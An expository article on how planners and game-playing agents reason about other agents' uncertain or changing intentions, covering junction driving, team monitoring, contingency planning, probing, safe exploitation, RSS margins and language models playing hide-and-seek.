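A planner that has the right of way must still decide how to respond to a waiting car that might pull out. Suppose it gives "yield" a probability of 0.8 and "go" a probability of 0.2. Acting on the most likely intention would mean holding its speed, but a crash is much worse than a delay. If the delay from braking counts as a loss of 1 and a crash as a loss of 100, holding speed has an expected loss of 20 (0.2 × 100), so the planner should brake. It should hold speed only if the probability of "go" is below 1 percent.

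A planner that follows this reasoning may never get past a side road. If it allows for a 2 percent chance of a switch per step, its belief in "yield" can only just meet the standard, and with a 10 percent allowance it would brake for every waiting car. A real crash is also far worse than a hundred short delays. Roboticists call this excessive caution the frozen robot problem. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) point out in *When to Probe and When to Act* that better prediction may not solve it, because the remaining uncertainty can still keep a planner overly cautious.

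The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the decision as final. In practice, the planner can observe the other driver again, delay the choice, act in a way that makes the driver's intention clearer, or limit the harm from a wrong guess.

### Choosing what to check, and how often

Checking an assumption takes computation, sensor time or messages, so a planner can't check everything about many agents at every step. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, named this the monitoring selectivity problem. They encountered it while building simulated helicopter pilots. In one run, two attackers and a scout flew to a waypoint, where the attackers were supposed to land while the scout flew on. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the waypoint and followed the scout toward the enemy. None of the pilots detected the error, because each assumed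 that the others were following the shared plan unless a message indicated otherwise. People watching the display usually spotted such failures quickly.

Kaminka and Tambe then had one attacker infer its teammates' plans from their movements, and tested this on all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. Six of these left the team in disagreement. Some movements fitted several plans; a scout flying forward, for example, might have detected the waypoint or missed it. When the attacker resolved such doubts by assuming as much agreement as possible, it raised no false alarms but missed two of the six disagreements. When it assumed as much disagreement as possible, it caught all six but also falsely reported a disagreement in the other two cases. An attacker that used both rules, and contacted its teammates only when the rules gave different results, would need to contact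 them in four of the eight cases.

Using the first rule, the scout caught both failures the attacker had missed. Attackers land under one plan and fly under the other, so the scout could tell which plan they were following. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms if, for any two of its plans, at least one member visibly behaves differently under each, and everyone watches those members. In the helicopter team, each pilot met this condition for some pair of plans, so every pilot had to be watched. The proof also assumes that each pilot's true plan is among the hypotheses its teammates consider, so it doesn't apply when that plan is missing.

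Agents could instead report what they are doing, but that requires many messages. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, estimate that a team of 11 agents running a simulated evacuation would need about 50,000 messages in 15 minutes to report their state regularly, or 2,000 to report only changes. The agents normally exchanged about 100, so the monitoring system worked from those routine messages. It also used silence as evidence: if a team was expected to announce the end of a step and hadn't, it probably hadn't finished the step. The system averaged 84 percent accuracy when it used knowledge of how the team coordinates, and 4 percent when it didn't.

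The fastest version saves computation by considering only hypotheses in which teammates agree on their joint plan. It therefore can't represent an agent that has departed from that plan, as the attacker did when it missed the waypoint. Contradictory messages may still reveal the problem.

*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes assistants built for people supervising army units and robot teams. The assistants compare incoming reports with the conditions the plan depends on, such as a teammate being in position on time, and with standing safety rules. They also estimate the value of an alert by weighing how useful the information is against how disruptive the interruption would be. An alert about something the person already knows is usually worth little, but a robot falling steadily behind schedule can justify one before it misses its deadline.

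Domain experts judged fewer than 10 percent of the alerts unwanted. For comparison, Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a pediatric intensive care unit that found 86 percent of alarms were false. The 10 percent figure doesn't include problems that should have triggered an alert but didn't. The assistants flag unexpected enemy activity but don't infer what the enemy intends.

At the junction, a plan to pass might depend on the waiting car staying behind the line for the next three seconds. The planner should closely monitor whether the car stays there, but it doesn't need to predict which way the driver will turn afterward.

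How often a planner should check an assumption depends partly on how fast things change. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores by reaching them in time. A bold agent finished each plan before reconsidering it, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time on reconsideration that rarely changed anything. When the world changed fast, the cautious agent did better because the bold one kept heading for holes that had disappeared. A planner faces a similar choice when it decides how often to check an assumption about another agent, although the agents in this study were reconsidering their own intentions and the holes didn't react to them.

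A rough calculation shows how the costs combine. Suppose a check costs $c$, the other agent switches with probability $s$ at each step, and every step spent on a stale assumption costs $L$. If the planner checks every $n$ steps, a switch goes unnoticed for about half that interval on average, so the cost per step is

$$\frac{c}{n}+\frac{sLn}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{sL}}$$

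If the other agent has a 2 percent chance of changing its intention at each step, and the loss $L$ from a step based on an outdated assumption equals the loss $c$ from a check, the planner should check every ten steps. If $L$ is a hundred times $c$, it should check at every step. An agent that changes its intention four times as often needs checking only twice as often. The formula assumes that one check is enough to identify the agent's current intention, which is rarely true at a junction.

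Ideally, a planner would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan. It can't know that beforehand, but in practice it can watch the conditions its plan depends on instead.

### Keeping more than one plan open

A planner can often put off the choice between two plans by finding a first move that suits both. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver approaching a jaywalking pedestrian who may continue across or turn back. The driver can gamble on the more likely direction or stop and wait. An experienced driver might instead ease off the accelerator and prepare to pass on either side, expecting the pedestrian's intention to become clear soon.

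Their method computes one trajectory for each possible intention $\theta$ and minimizes the average cost, weighted by the belief $b(\theta)$:

$$\min\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,J(\tau_\theta)\quad\text{with the same controls in every }\tau_\theta\text{ before time }t_b$$

Here $J(\tau_\theta)$ is the cost of the trajectory for intention $\theta$, and $t_b$ is the branching time, when the planner is expected to have identified the true intention. If $t_b$ is the present, the trajectories can differ from the start, so the planner has to pick one, usually the one for the most likely intention. If $t_b$ is the end of the plan, a single trajectory has to be safe under every intention, which often means stopping.

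To estimate the branching time, the planner simulates the other agent following each possible intention perfectly. It updates its belief on those simulated movements and finds when it would be nearly certain of the true intention, whichever one that is. This takes three observations at the junction, where the odds are four to one per observation, if the planner starts with an even belief and uses the certainty threshold from Peters and colleagues. At two observations a second, that is 1.5 seconds.

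Suppose the self-driving car is 50 meters from the side road and traveling at 13 meters per second, about 30 miles an hour. In 1.5 seconds it covers 20 meters, which leaves 30. Braking gently, at 3 meters per second squared, it needs 28 meters to stop, so it can hold its speed and still have both plans available when it expects to have more information. If it started 40 meters away, holding its speed would leave only 20 meters, so the shared part of the plan would have to include some braking.

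The estimate is optimistic because real drivers don't follow an intention perfectly. A yielding driver in the junction example slows in only four out of five observations, so reaching the same certainty takes about five observations on average. By then the car would have traveled more than 30 meters and could no longer stop gently. The planner therefore has to re-estimate the branching time at every step and start braking if the other driver's intention is still unclear.

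Peters and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the jaywalking scene and of a highway overtaking maneuver, with 70 starting positions for each of the other road users. Their planner failed in fewer than 1 percent of runs, while planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often. It also lost less time and comfort than a planner that assumed its uncertainty would never resolve. However, each simulated person kept one intention throughout, and that intention was always on the planner's list. The tests therefore show that the method handles ambiguity well, but not how it handles people who change their intention or have one that isn't on the list.

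With several other agents, one branching time may not be enough, because a nearby pedestrian usually reveals an intention before a distant one does. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) let the plan branch separately for each agent. In 100 simulated crossings with a second person following the first, the robot passed both people safely in 66 percent of runs with one branching time and 94 percent with two. The remaining failures tended to occur when the second person followed closely, which left little time to adapt. Each plan took an average of 0.46 seconds to compute, but the simulation advanced in 0.2-second steps, so the method as tested was too slow to run in real time.

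### Acting to find out

Waiting for another driver to reveal an intention can fail if that driver is waiting too. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) describes a car turning left across the path of another car that may or may not yield. The turning car has to start entering the intersection before the other driver's response can show whether they will yield. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, therefore distinguishes passive contingency planning, which branches on predictions of what others will do, from active contingency planning, in which those predictions depend on the planner's own actions.

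A probe is an action that a planner chooses partly for what the response will reveal. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, gives the example of a car that nudges toward a human driver's lane to test how that person drives. Simulations and a user study suggested that probing gave significantly better estimates than watching passively. A cooking robot can likewise lead its human partner to take informative actions.

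*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares several planners in a simulated lane merge. Two were overconfident that an approaching vehicle would yield, and crashed into it. Another, which predicted the other vehicle's path without considering its own influence on it, was too cautious. The probing planner completed the merge.

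Probing has a cost, though. In a lane merge that *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* illustrates, the car's control effort rose during the probe, because it also had to be ready for an aggressive response. A simple rule compares the costs. Suppose that going ahead succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise costs $C_{\text{fail}}$, and that a probe costs $C_{\text{probe}}$ and settles the question. Probing first pays if

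$$q<1-\frac{C_{\text{probe}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

*D-World* (2026) proves a threshold of this form for a robot that is unsure whether one of its own actions will work. If a failure wastes a minute and a probe takes three seconds, the robot should probe unless it is at least 95 percent sure of success. In traffic, a crash is so much worse than a nudge that a planner following this rule would nearly always probe, as long as the nudge is safe and the response is informative.

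An agent's response doesn't always reveal what it intends. In a simulation in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), an assistant had two moves to help a user reach whichever of two goals the user preferred. It could use the first move as a probe, proposing an intermediate step to see whether the user accepted it. The assistant didn't probe when users had little reason to reject the wrong step, but when they had a strong reason, it probed every time and succeeded substantially more often. An assistant that probed at random did much worse, so the benefit depends on choosing a suitable probe and planning how to use the answer.

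A planner also has to decide when to stop probing. Wang and colleagues' planner estimates a characteristic of the other driver, such as aggressiveness, and measures the estimate's certainty by its "clarity", $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate. The planner's objective includes a penalty for low clarity. Halving the variance from 1 to 0.5 raises clarity from 0.5 to 0.67, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95. As the estimate improves, further probing raises clarity less, so the planner gives up less progress to probe. In 5,000 simulations, the planner completed 94.6 percent of lane merges and 93.2 percent of crossings at an unsignalized intersection. These were the best results among the methods compared, but the planner still crashed in 1.2 percent of the merges.

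The planner uses the same clarity score to set its safety margin, which shrinks as the estimate improves. This is risky if drivers can change their minds. Wang and colleagues assume that the driver's characteristic stays fixed, so in their model the uncertainty never grows. If a driver becomes impatient late in the interaction, the planner's assumption will be out of date when its margin is smallest. If the planner allowed for a switch at each step, as in the junction calculation, it would keep some uncertainty in its estimate and therefore some of its margin.

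A probe can also make a driver yield when they hadn't meant to. That hardly matters for the merge, but a planner that now treats the driver as cooperative may rely too much on their cooperation a minute later.

### Limiting the loss if the model is wrong

A planner can also limit how much it relies on its model of the other agent. In matching pennies, suppose the planner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and its opponent model predicts heads 70 percent of the time. Always showing heads earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round if the model is right. An opponent who notices can switch to tails and win every round. Mixing in some tails reduces both the gain and the risk:

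| How often the planner shows heads | Average gain per round if the model is right | Largest average loss per round if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 1 |

How much risk a planner should accept depends on the evidence for its model. If that evidence is seven heads in ten rounds, the planner shouldn't rely on the model much, because a fair coin produces seven or more heads in ten tosses 17 percent of the time.

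In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced the restricted Nash response, which makes explicit how much the planner trusts its model of the opponent. The planner assumes that the opponent plays as the model predicts with probability $p$, and plays whatever hurts the planner most with probability $1-p$. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. When $p$ is 1, the planner exploits the predicted play as much as possible, and when $p$ is 0, it ignores the model and plays a standard equilibrium strategy.

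In matching pennies, the best strategy changes abruptly. Always showing heads earns 0.4 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise, so it beats showing heads half the time only if $p$ exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. Below that, the planner should show heads half the time. The intermediate strategies in the table are optimal only at exactly 5/7, because the possible gain rises in fixed proportion to the possible loss. Poker offers many more ways to exploit an opponent, some much riskier than others. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found that a poker player could greatly reduce its possible loss from a wrong model by giving up a little of the gain from exploiting its opponent.

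Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter standard, which they call safe exploitation. Over the whole repeated game, the player's expected winnings must never fall below what an equilibrium strategy guarantees, whatever the opponent does. The player can risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. These mistakes, called "gifts", are moves that lose on average even against an equilibrium strategy. The player must measure its gains by expected winnings rather than actual winnings, which may have come from luck.

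In matching pennies, the opponent can't give the planner any gifts, because a player who shows heads half the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Under this standard, the planner can never exploit the 70 percent model, and showing heads even 60 percent of the time is unsafe. Suppose the rules gave the opponent a third move that gives the planner 0.1. After the opponent had made that mistake twice, the planner could safely show heads 60 percent of the time for one round, because it would lose on average at most the 0.2 it had gained.

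Both methods protect a player whose model is wrong for any reason, including a switch or a missing hypothesis. The planner doesn't have to detect the error first, as it would if it relied on a runtime test like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's. But both methods prepare for an opponent that picks the most damaging response. An oncoming car could swerve across the center line at any moment, and a planner that prepared for that would never drive.

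### Planning for bounded worst cases

A planner for a car can instead prepare for the worst that other road users could reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules of this kind at the driving-technology company Mobileye and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). When following another car, for example, the planner doesn't guess whether the driver ahead intends to brake. It assumes that they may brake at any moment, up to a set limit, and keeps at least the distance

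$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may take a time $\rho$ to respond and may accelerate at up to $a$ until it does. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_f$ at most.

The required gap is about 40 meters if both cars travel at 20 meters per second, the response time is half a second, acceleration is 2 meters per second squared, and the rear car brakes at 4 meters per second squared and the front car at 8. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS in a theorem prover and proves that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel, as long as the cars behave within the model's limits.

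At a junction, the waiting driver has a duty to yield, and the planner can rely on that while the driver can still stop before the line. With the same numbers, a car creeping at 1 meter per second needs 1.25 meters to stop. If it gets closer to the line than that without stopping, the planner has to respond, even though its own car has the right of way. The planner drops its assumption that the driver will yield when this measurable distance becomes too short, rather than when its belief about the driver's intention crosses a threshold.

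The IEEE 2846-2022 standard applies the same idea more generally. It lists the assumptions about other road users that an automated driving system's safety model must account for in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It doesn't prescribe the values, so someone else has to decide what counts as a reasonable worst case.

Critics object that worst-case margins make vehicles drive too cautiously. In dense traffic, another driver will soon move into a 40-meter gap, and the self-driving car then has to drop back to restore it. A fixed margin also doesn't shrink when the planner has good reason to be confident about the other driver. Wang and colleagues note that overly conservative margins can themselves freeze a vehicle in place.

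Supporters of RSS can reply that its limits exclude extreme behavior so that cars can keep moving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the rules as allowing a car to drive assertively but not aggressively. At the junction, a car following RSS is less cautious than the planner that weighed a crash against a delay. That planner brakes for any driver it is less than 99 percent sure about, while the RSS car keeps going as long as the other car can still stop.

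I find the reply convincing for the junction but less so for the gap in dense traffic, where the result depends mainly on the numbers.

If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 meters per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls from 40 meters to 13, but the guarantee then fails on a wet road where the car can't brake that hard. The promise of zero accidents also holds only if every car follows the rules. A driver looking at a phone may be able to stop but still roll out into the self-driving car's path. RSS blames the driver for that crash and requires the self-driving car to avoid it if it can do so without causing another, but by then there may not be enough room.

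## Experiments in games with opponents that change strategy

In a game, the experimenter can program the opponent and choose when it switches strategy, then measure how long the planner takes to detect the switch and count its false alarms. This delay is hard to measure with real drivers, because nobody can record the moment when a driver decides to go instead of yielding. Some programmed opponents also calculate explicit beliefs about the planner, so the experimenter can check whether the planner has inferred those beliefs correctly. The planner loses only points when it makes a wrong assumption, and a computer can replay the game thousands of times.

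### Relearning the opponent after a switch

An agent can learn a model of how its opponent plays, then watch for signs that the model is out of date. In MDP-CL, a 2014 algorithm from the line of work that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues survey, the agent first explores to learn how the opponent responds to recent moves, then computes and plays the best reply. Meanwhile, it periodically learns another model from recent rounds. If the two models differ by more than a set threshold, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched strategies and starts learning again.

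Suppose the agent makes this comparison every 50 rounds, using the latest 50. If the opponent switches 25 rounds before a comparison, half of the recent data still comes from the old strategy, so the two models look only about half as different as they should. The agent may then miss the switch until the next comparison, 75 rounds after it happened. A shorter window would reduce the delay, but chance differences would trigger more restarts. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that MDP-CL also doesn't store the old model. If the opponent returns to an earlier strategy, the agent has to learn it again.

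*Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) introduced DriftER, a method that needs only one model of the opponent. The agent predicts each of the opponent's moves and tracks how often it is wrong. It concludes that the opponent has changed strategy when the error rate, with an allowance for sampling noise, keeps rising over recent rounds.

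Looking for a rise in the error rate is faster than waiting for the rate to become high. Suppose the agent has made five wrong predictions in 100 rounds, and after the opponent switches strategy it is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate climbs to 9 percent after ten more rounds, but takes 50 rounds to reach 20 percent. An opponent that was always somewhat unpredictable is also less likely to cause a false alarm, because the agent's error rate against it is high but steady. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues prove that DriftER detects switches with high probability. It outperformed earlier algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Power TAC, a simulated energy market.

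Some strategy switches cause no prediction errors. *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues) gives the example of an opponent that plays Bully, a strategy of always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent's best reply is to always defect too. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, it copies the agent's defections and so behaves exactly as it did before. The agent's predictions remain perfect, although it could now earn more by cooperating.

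Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) designed their algorithm, R-max#, to keep exploring after it has learned a good reply to the opponent's strategy. They prove that it will detect when the opponent switches strategy and learn a new model, and they report that it earned higher average rewards than earlier opponent-modeling algorithms in two test domains.

Exploring can lose points, and the earlier formula for how often to check an assumption can estimate how often to do it. In a game with the common payoffs of 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a player who cooperates alone, an agent loses 1 point by trying cooperation once against a defecting opponent. If it misses the opponent's change to tit-for-tat, it loses 2 points a round. If such a change happens about once in 100 rounds, the agent should test for it every ten rounds.

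### Reusing replies to familiar strategies

Relearning is wasteful if the opponent has only a few strategies and keeps returning to them. Benjamin Rosman, Majd Hawasly and Subramanian Ramamoorthy developed Bayesian policy reuse (BPR) for agents facing unfamiliar tasks. The agent starts with a library of ready-made policies and a record of the reward each one usually gets. *Identifying and tracking switching, non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) extended BPR to opponents in a method called BPR+. The agent uses the rewards it receives to update its belief about the opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule.

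In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating earns about 3 points a round against tit-for-tat and nothing against Bully, so a planner that does this can identify its opponent within a few rounds. Always defecting earns about 1 point a round against either, so the rewards barely change the planner's belief about which one it faces.

*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, by Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, describes BPR+, an algorithm that keeps a library of opponent models and a belief about which strategy the opponent is using. When rewards fit a different known strategy better, the belief shifts toward it. If the agent's policies perform worse than they should, BPR+ learns a new opponent model and adds it to the library. It was tested in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, Bully and Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move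 after a good result and changes it after a bad one. BPR+ reacted quickly to switches and earned higher average rewards than earlier methods. However, it assumes that the opponent won't switch again while the agent is learning a new model.

In 2018, Yan Zheng and colleagues combined BPR+ with neural networks so that it could handle games with too many situations to list. The resulting algorithm, Deep BPR+, uses both the rewards and the opponent's behavior as evidence. It also transfers knowledge from its existing policies when it has to learn a new one.

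### Opponents that reason about the agent

These methods assume that the opponent switches at random among fixed strategies. An opponent may instead predict what the agent will do and choose the best reply, perhaps using BPR itself. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, designed a method called Bayes-ToMoP for this case. As in BPR, the agent keeps a belief $\beta(j)$ that the opponent is using strategy $j$. It also keeps a second belief, about which policy the opponent expects the agent to play. From the second belief it works out the strategy $\hat\jmath$ that the opponent would then choose. It combines this prediction with $\beta$ as follows:

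$$b(j)=\begin{cases}(1-c)\,\beta(j)+c & \text{if } j=\hat\jmath\\(1-c)\,\beta(j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the agent's confidence that the opponent is reasoning in this way. Suppose the agent estimates from its rewards that the opponent will attack on the left with probability 0.6 and on the right with probability 0.4, but predicts that a reasoning opponent would go right. The experiments started with $c = 0.3$, which makes the combined probability of an attack on the right 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.58, so the agent defends the right instead of the left.

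The agent's confidence in its prediction grows while its win rate over recent games holds steady or rises, and drops when the win rate falls. If the win rate falls to a threshold of 0.7, the agent stops using the prediction, or resumes using it if it had stopped.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in a soccer game on a seven-by-seven grid, against an opponent with six strategies that each approached the goal differently. The table gives the average percentage of games won. DRON, one of the comparison methods, is a neural network that blends several expert networks without explicitly identifying the opponent's strategy.

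| Method | Opponent that uses BPR | Opponent that switches at random between fixed strategies | Opponent that alternates between BPR and fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 49.8 | 99.4 | 66.3 |
| DRON | 74.8 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6 | 99.5 | 78.9 |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

BPR won about half its games against an opponent that also used BPR, as expected when both sides play the same way. Bayes-ToMoP won nearly all its games against the same opponent because it could predict what that opponent would do. It took slightly longer than BPR to identify an opponent that switched strategies at random, since it first had to establish that the opponent wasn't reasoning about it.

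The advantage depends on reasoning exactly one step further than the opponent. When two copies of Bayes-ToMoP played each other, neither could exploit the other, and the same was true of two copies of BPR. The opponents in the table used only strategies that the agent already knew.

Yang and colleagues used a separate test for opponents whose strategy is not among the agent's hypotheses. If the agent's win rate over a fixed number of recent games falls below a threshold, it infers that the opponent is using an unknown strategy and starts learning a response. For example, if an unfamiliar strategy reduces the agent's chance of winning each game to one half, an agent using a ten-game window and a threshold of 0.7 has an 83 percent chance of detecting it in any given window. A longer window makes the test more accurate but delays detection.

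In the experiment, the opponent switched to an unlisted strategy at the 200th game. Bayes-ToMoP and BPR+ both detected the change and eventually learned a good reply, and deep BPR+ learned faster because it could transfer knowledge. A related method that considered only known strategies failed. But a low win rate can have causes other than an unknown strategy. An opponent that reasons as deeply as the agent might also limit it to winning half its games, and the agent would then be learning a reply to a strategy that keeps changing.

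### Detecting a switch from actions

Rewards are poor evidence when they come rarely. Mridul and colleagues developed a method, OPS-DeMo, that uses only the other agent's actions. It keeps a running error for every policy on its list. If a policy gave probability $p(a)$ to the action that the other agent took, the new error is $1-p(a)$. Even a correct policy produces some error, because the other agent's actions are partly random, so the method subtracts an allowance $d$ at every step:

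$$E\leftarrow E+\bigl(1-p(a)\bigr)-d,\qquad d=\alpha\sum_{a'}p(a')\bigl(1-p(a')\bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The sum is the expected error if the other agent is following the policy. The last fraction is the expected error if the other agent is choosing at random among $n$ actions, and the strictness $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The running error stays between zero and a fixed threshold. When the currently assumed policy's running error reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the policy with the lowest running error and halves that error to avoid switching again immediately.

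At the junction, a yielding driver slows with probability 0.8. Under "yield", slowing gives an error of 0.2 and failing to slow gives 0.8. With a strictness of 0.9, the allowance is 0.338, so the running error falls by an average of 0.018 per observation while the driver is yielding and rises by an average of 0.342 once the driver has decided to go. With a threshold of 2, the planner would then drop "yield" after about six observations. Whether the driver had slowed ten times before or a hundred makes no difference, because the running error can't go below zero.

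Raising the strictness to 0.99 increases the average rise only slightly, to 0.358, but nearly eliminates the fall, reducing it to 0.002. Chance errors then accumulate and cause more false alarms. In their own experiments, Mridul and colleagues found that higher strictness identified the other agent's policy more accurately, but they warn that it can also cause false alarms.

Researchers tested OPS-DeMo in a game where two predators hunt two prey on a ten-by-ten grid. One predator switched every 100 steps between chasing one prey and chasing the other, and its partner had to catch the remaining prey. With OPS-DeMo, the partner earned an average reward of 89.97 per hunt. A partner trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, alongside a teammate that switched in the same way, averaged 60.14. Its rewards also varied much more, because it sometimes failed to coordinate and missed the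 100-point reward for catching both prey.

The comparison shows that tracking a teammate's policy is useful, but not that OPS-DeMo tracks it better than other methods. The standard partner could not infer the teammate's policy, and Mridul and colleagues left out BPR+ and deep BPR+ because those methods need separate episodes with regular rewards. OPS-DeMo also started with both of the teammate's policies on its list.

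### Opponents that teach a false model

An opponent that knows how an agent updates can play one strategy to shape the agent's model, then switch to another that exploits that model. In matching pennies, suppose an agent counts how often its opponent shows each side and plays to match the more frequent one. The opponent shows heads in 70 of the first 100 rounds. If the agent shows heads in all 100, it is then 40 points ahead. The opponent then shows only tails. The agent keeps showing heads for 40 more rounds, until the counts are equal, and loses its 40-point lead.

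The opponent has only broken even so far, but if the stakes doubled after round 100, it would win 80 points in the second phase and finish 40 ahead. Teaching the agent a false model benefits the opponent when it loses fewer points doing so than it can gain afterward. An agent that noticed the switch within five rounds would lose only 10 points at the higher stakes and finish 30 ahead.

Outdated evidence can mislead an agent even if the opponent never planned to deceive it. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) simulated a poker player that dropped an exploitable habit halfway through the hands. As the number of hands grew, a model fitted to all of them predicted a higher value, but its actual value against the current opponent fell, and the gap widened from 0.38 to 0.51. A model fitted only to recent hands had a gap of about zero. The publicly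 visible evidence, pooled over all the hands, couldn't reveal the switch.

DiGiovanni (2021) studies agents whose opponents may try to "teach" them mistaken beliefs. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned by playing better. In some games, the regret of an agent that fails to adapt grows in proportion to the length of the game. DiGiovanni's defense combines change detection with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts as if it were true.

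Detecting a change in strategy is a limited defense, because the opponent may know how the detector works. If an agent reacts only when its win rate falls below 70 percent, the opponent can win almost 30 percent of the games without triggering a response. Safe exploitation limits what the agent can lose, whether or not it notices the change. The guaranteed minimum in the poker study also held after the opponent changed strategy, because it applies to every plan the opponent could follow on any hand.

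### Language models playing hide-and-seek

A language model can play these games from a written description, without a list of strategies or an explicit updating rule. It may still be modeling its opponent, but good results alone can't show this. *Beyond Successful Play*, which Hanbo Xie, Yue Zhao and Robert Wilson published in October 2026, separates the steps. Their version of hide-and-seek is matching pennies under another name: each player picks one of two actions, and the seeker wins a point from the hider if the actions match and loses one if they differ. Xie, Zhao and Wilson describe each round as a chain:

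$$h_t\;\rightarrow\;\hat q_t\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{BR}(\hat q_t)\;\rightarrow\;a_t\;\rightarrow\;r_t$$

The history $h_t$ holds both players' past choices and payoffs. The model can use it to form a forecast $\hat q_t$ of the probability that the opponent will choose action 1. The best response $\mathrm{BR}$ depends on the model's role. A seeker should choose the opponent's more likely action, and a hider should choose the other one. The model then makes its actual choice $a_t$, which gives the payoff $r_t$ and adds a round to the history. The model may choose badly even when its forecast is good, and it may win by luck when its forecast is bad.

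In the main live tests, each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against each opponent, whose type was hidden from it. Some opponents followed simple rules, while others updated explicit beliefs about the model. The most sophisticated opponent in the main tests, ToM2, modeled how another player learns. Because these opponents were programs, the researchers knew their exact beliefs and the probability of each action.

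A player who tossed a coin would break even on average, as in matching pennies. The Qwen2.5 language models did worse than that against ToM2. The version with 3 billion parameters lost an average of 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the version with 72 billion lost 13.0 and 16.1. A loss of 13 points means that the model made the right choice in only 37 percent of rounds, so ToM2 was evidently predicting its choices.

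Xie, Zhao and Wilson then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on examples of good choices. As seeker against ToM2, it went from losing an average of 13.5 points per match to gaining 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A second version, trained to state a prediction before choosing, also improved in both roles, so they tested its forecasts on six recorded matches. Its root-mean-square error was about 36 percentage points, while answering "50 percent" every time would have given an error of 23. Part of the error may be overconfidence, since the researchers measured how strongly the model favored one answer over the other. Even so, the improved play can't have come from accurate forecasts. The new payoffs are close to what a coin toss would earn, so the training may mainly have made the model harder to predict.

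A model can also predict an opponent's move and then choose an action that doesn't fit the prediction. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had to write down its prediction, the best action and its final choice. The final choice always matched the stated best action, but when the model played seeker, that action fitted its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. In most of the other decisions, it predicted where the opponent would be and then looked in the other place. When it played hider, the stated best action fitted its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions.

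The researchers used GPT-5.4 to test whether a stronger model could use a correct belief. They asked it for a forecast and a choice at each of 54 decisions from six recorded matches. When GPT-5.4 used its own estimate of the opponent's belief, it chose the best action in 36 cases, or 66.7 percent. When the researchers supplied the opponent's actual belief, it chose the best action in 52 cases, or 96.3 percent, and its typical forecast error fell from 21 to 12 percentage points. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the actual ones, so the improvement came from the content of the belief, not just from having a number in the prompt.

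The supplied belief was the opponent's estimate of what GPT-5.4 would do. This estimate makes the opponent's next move fairly easy to guess, because a hider who expects the seeker to choose action 1 will probably choose action 2. Xie, Zhao and Wilson acknowledge that a simple rule could produce the same improvement. Six matches are also a small sample, and the choices couldn't affect what the opponent did next.

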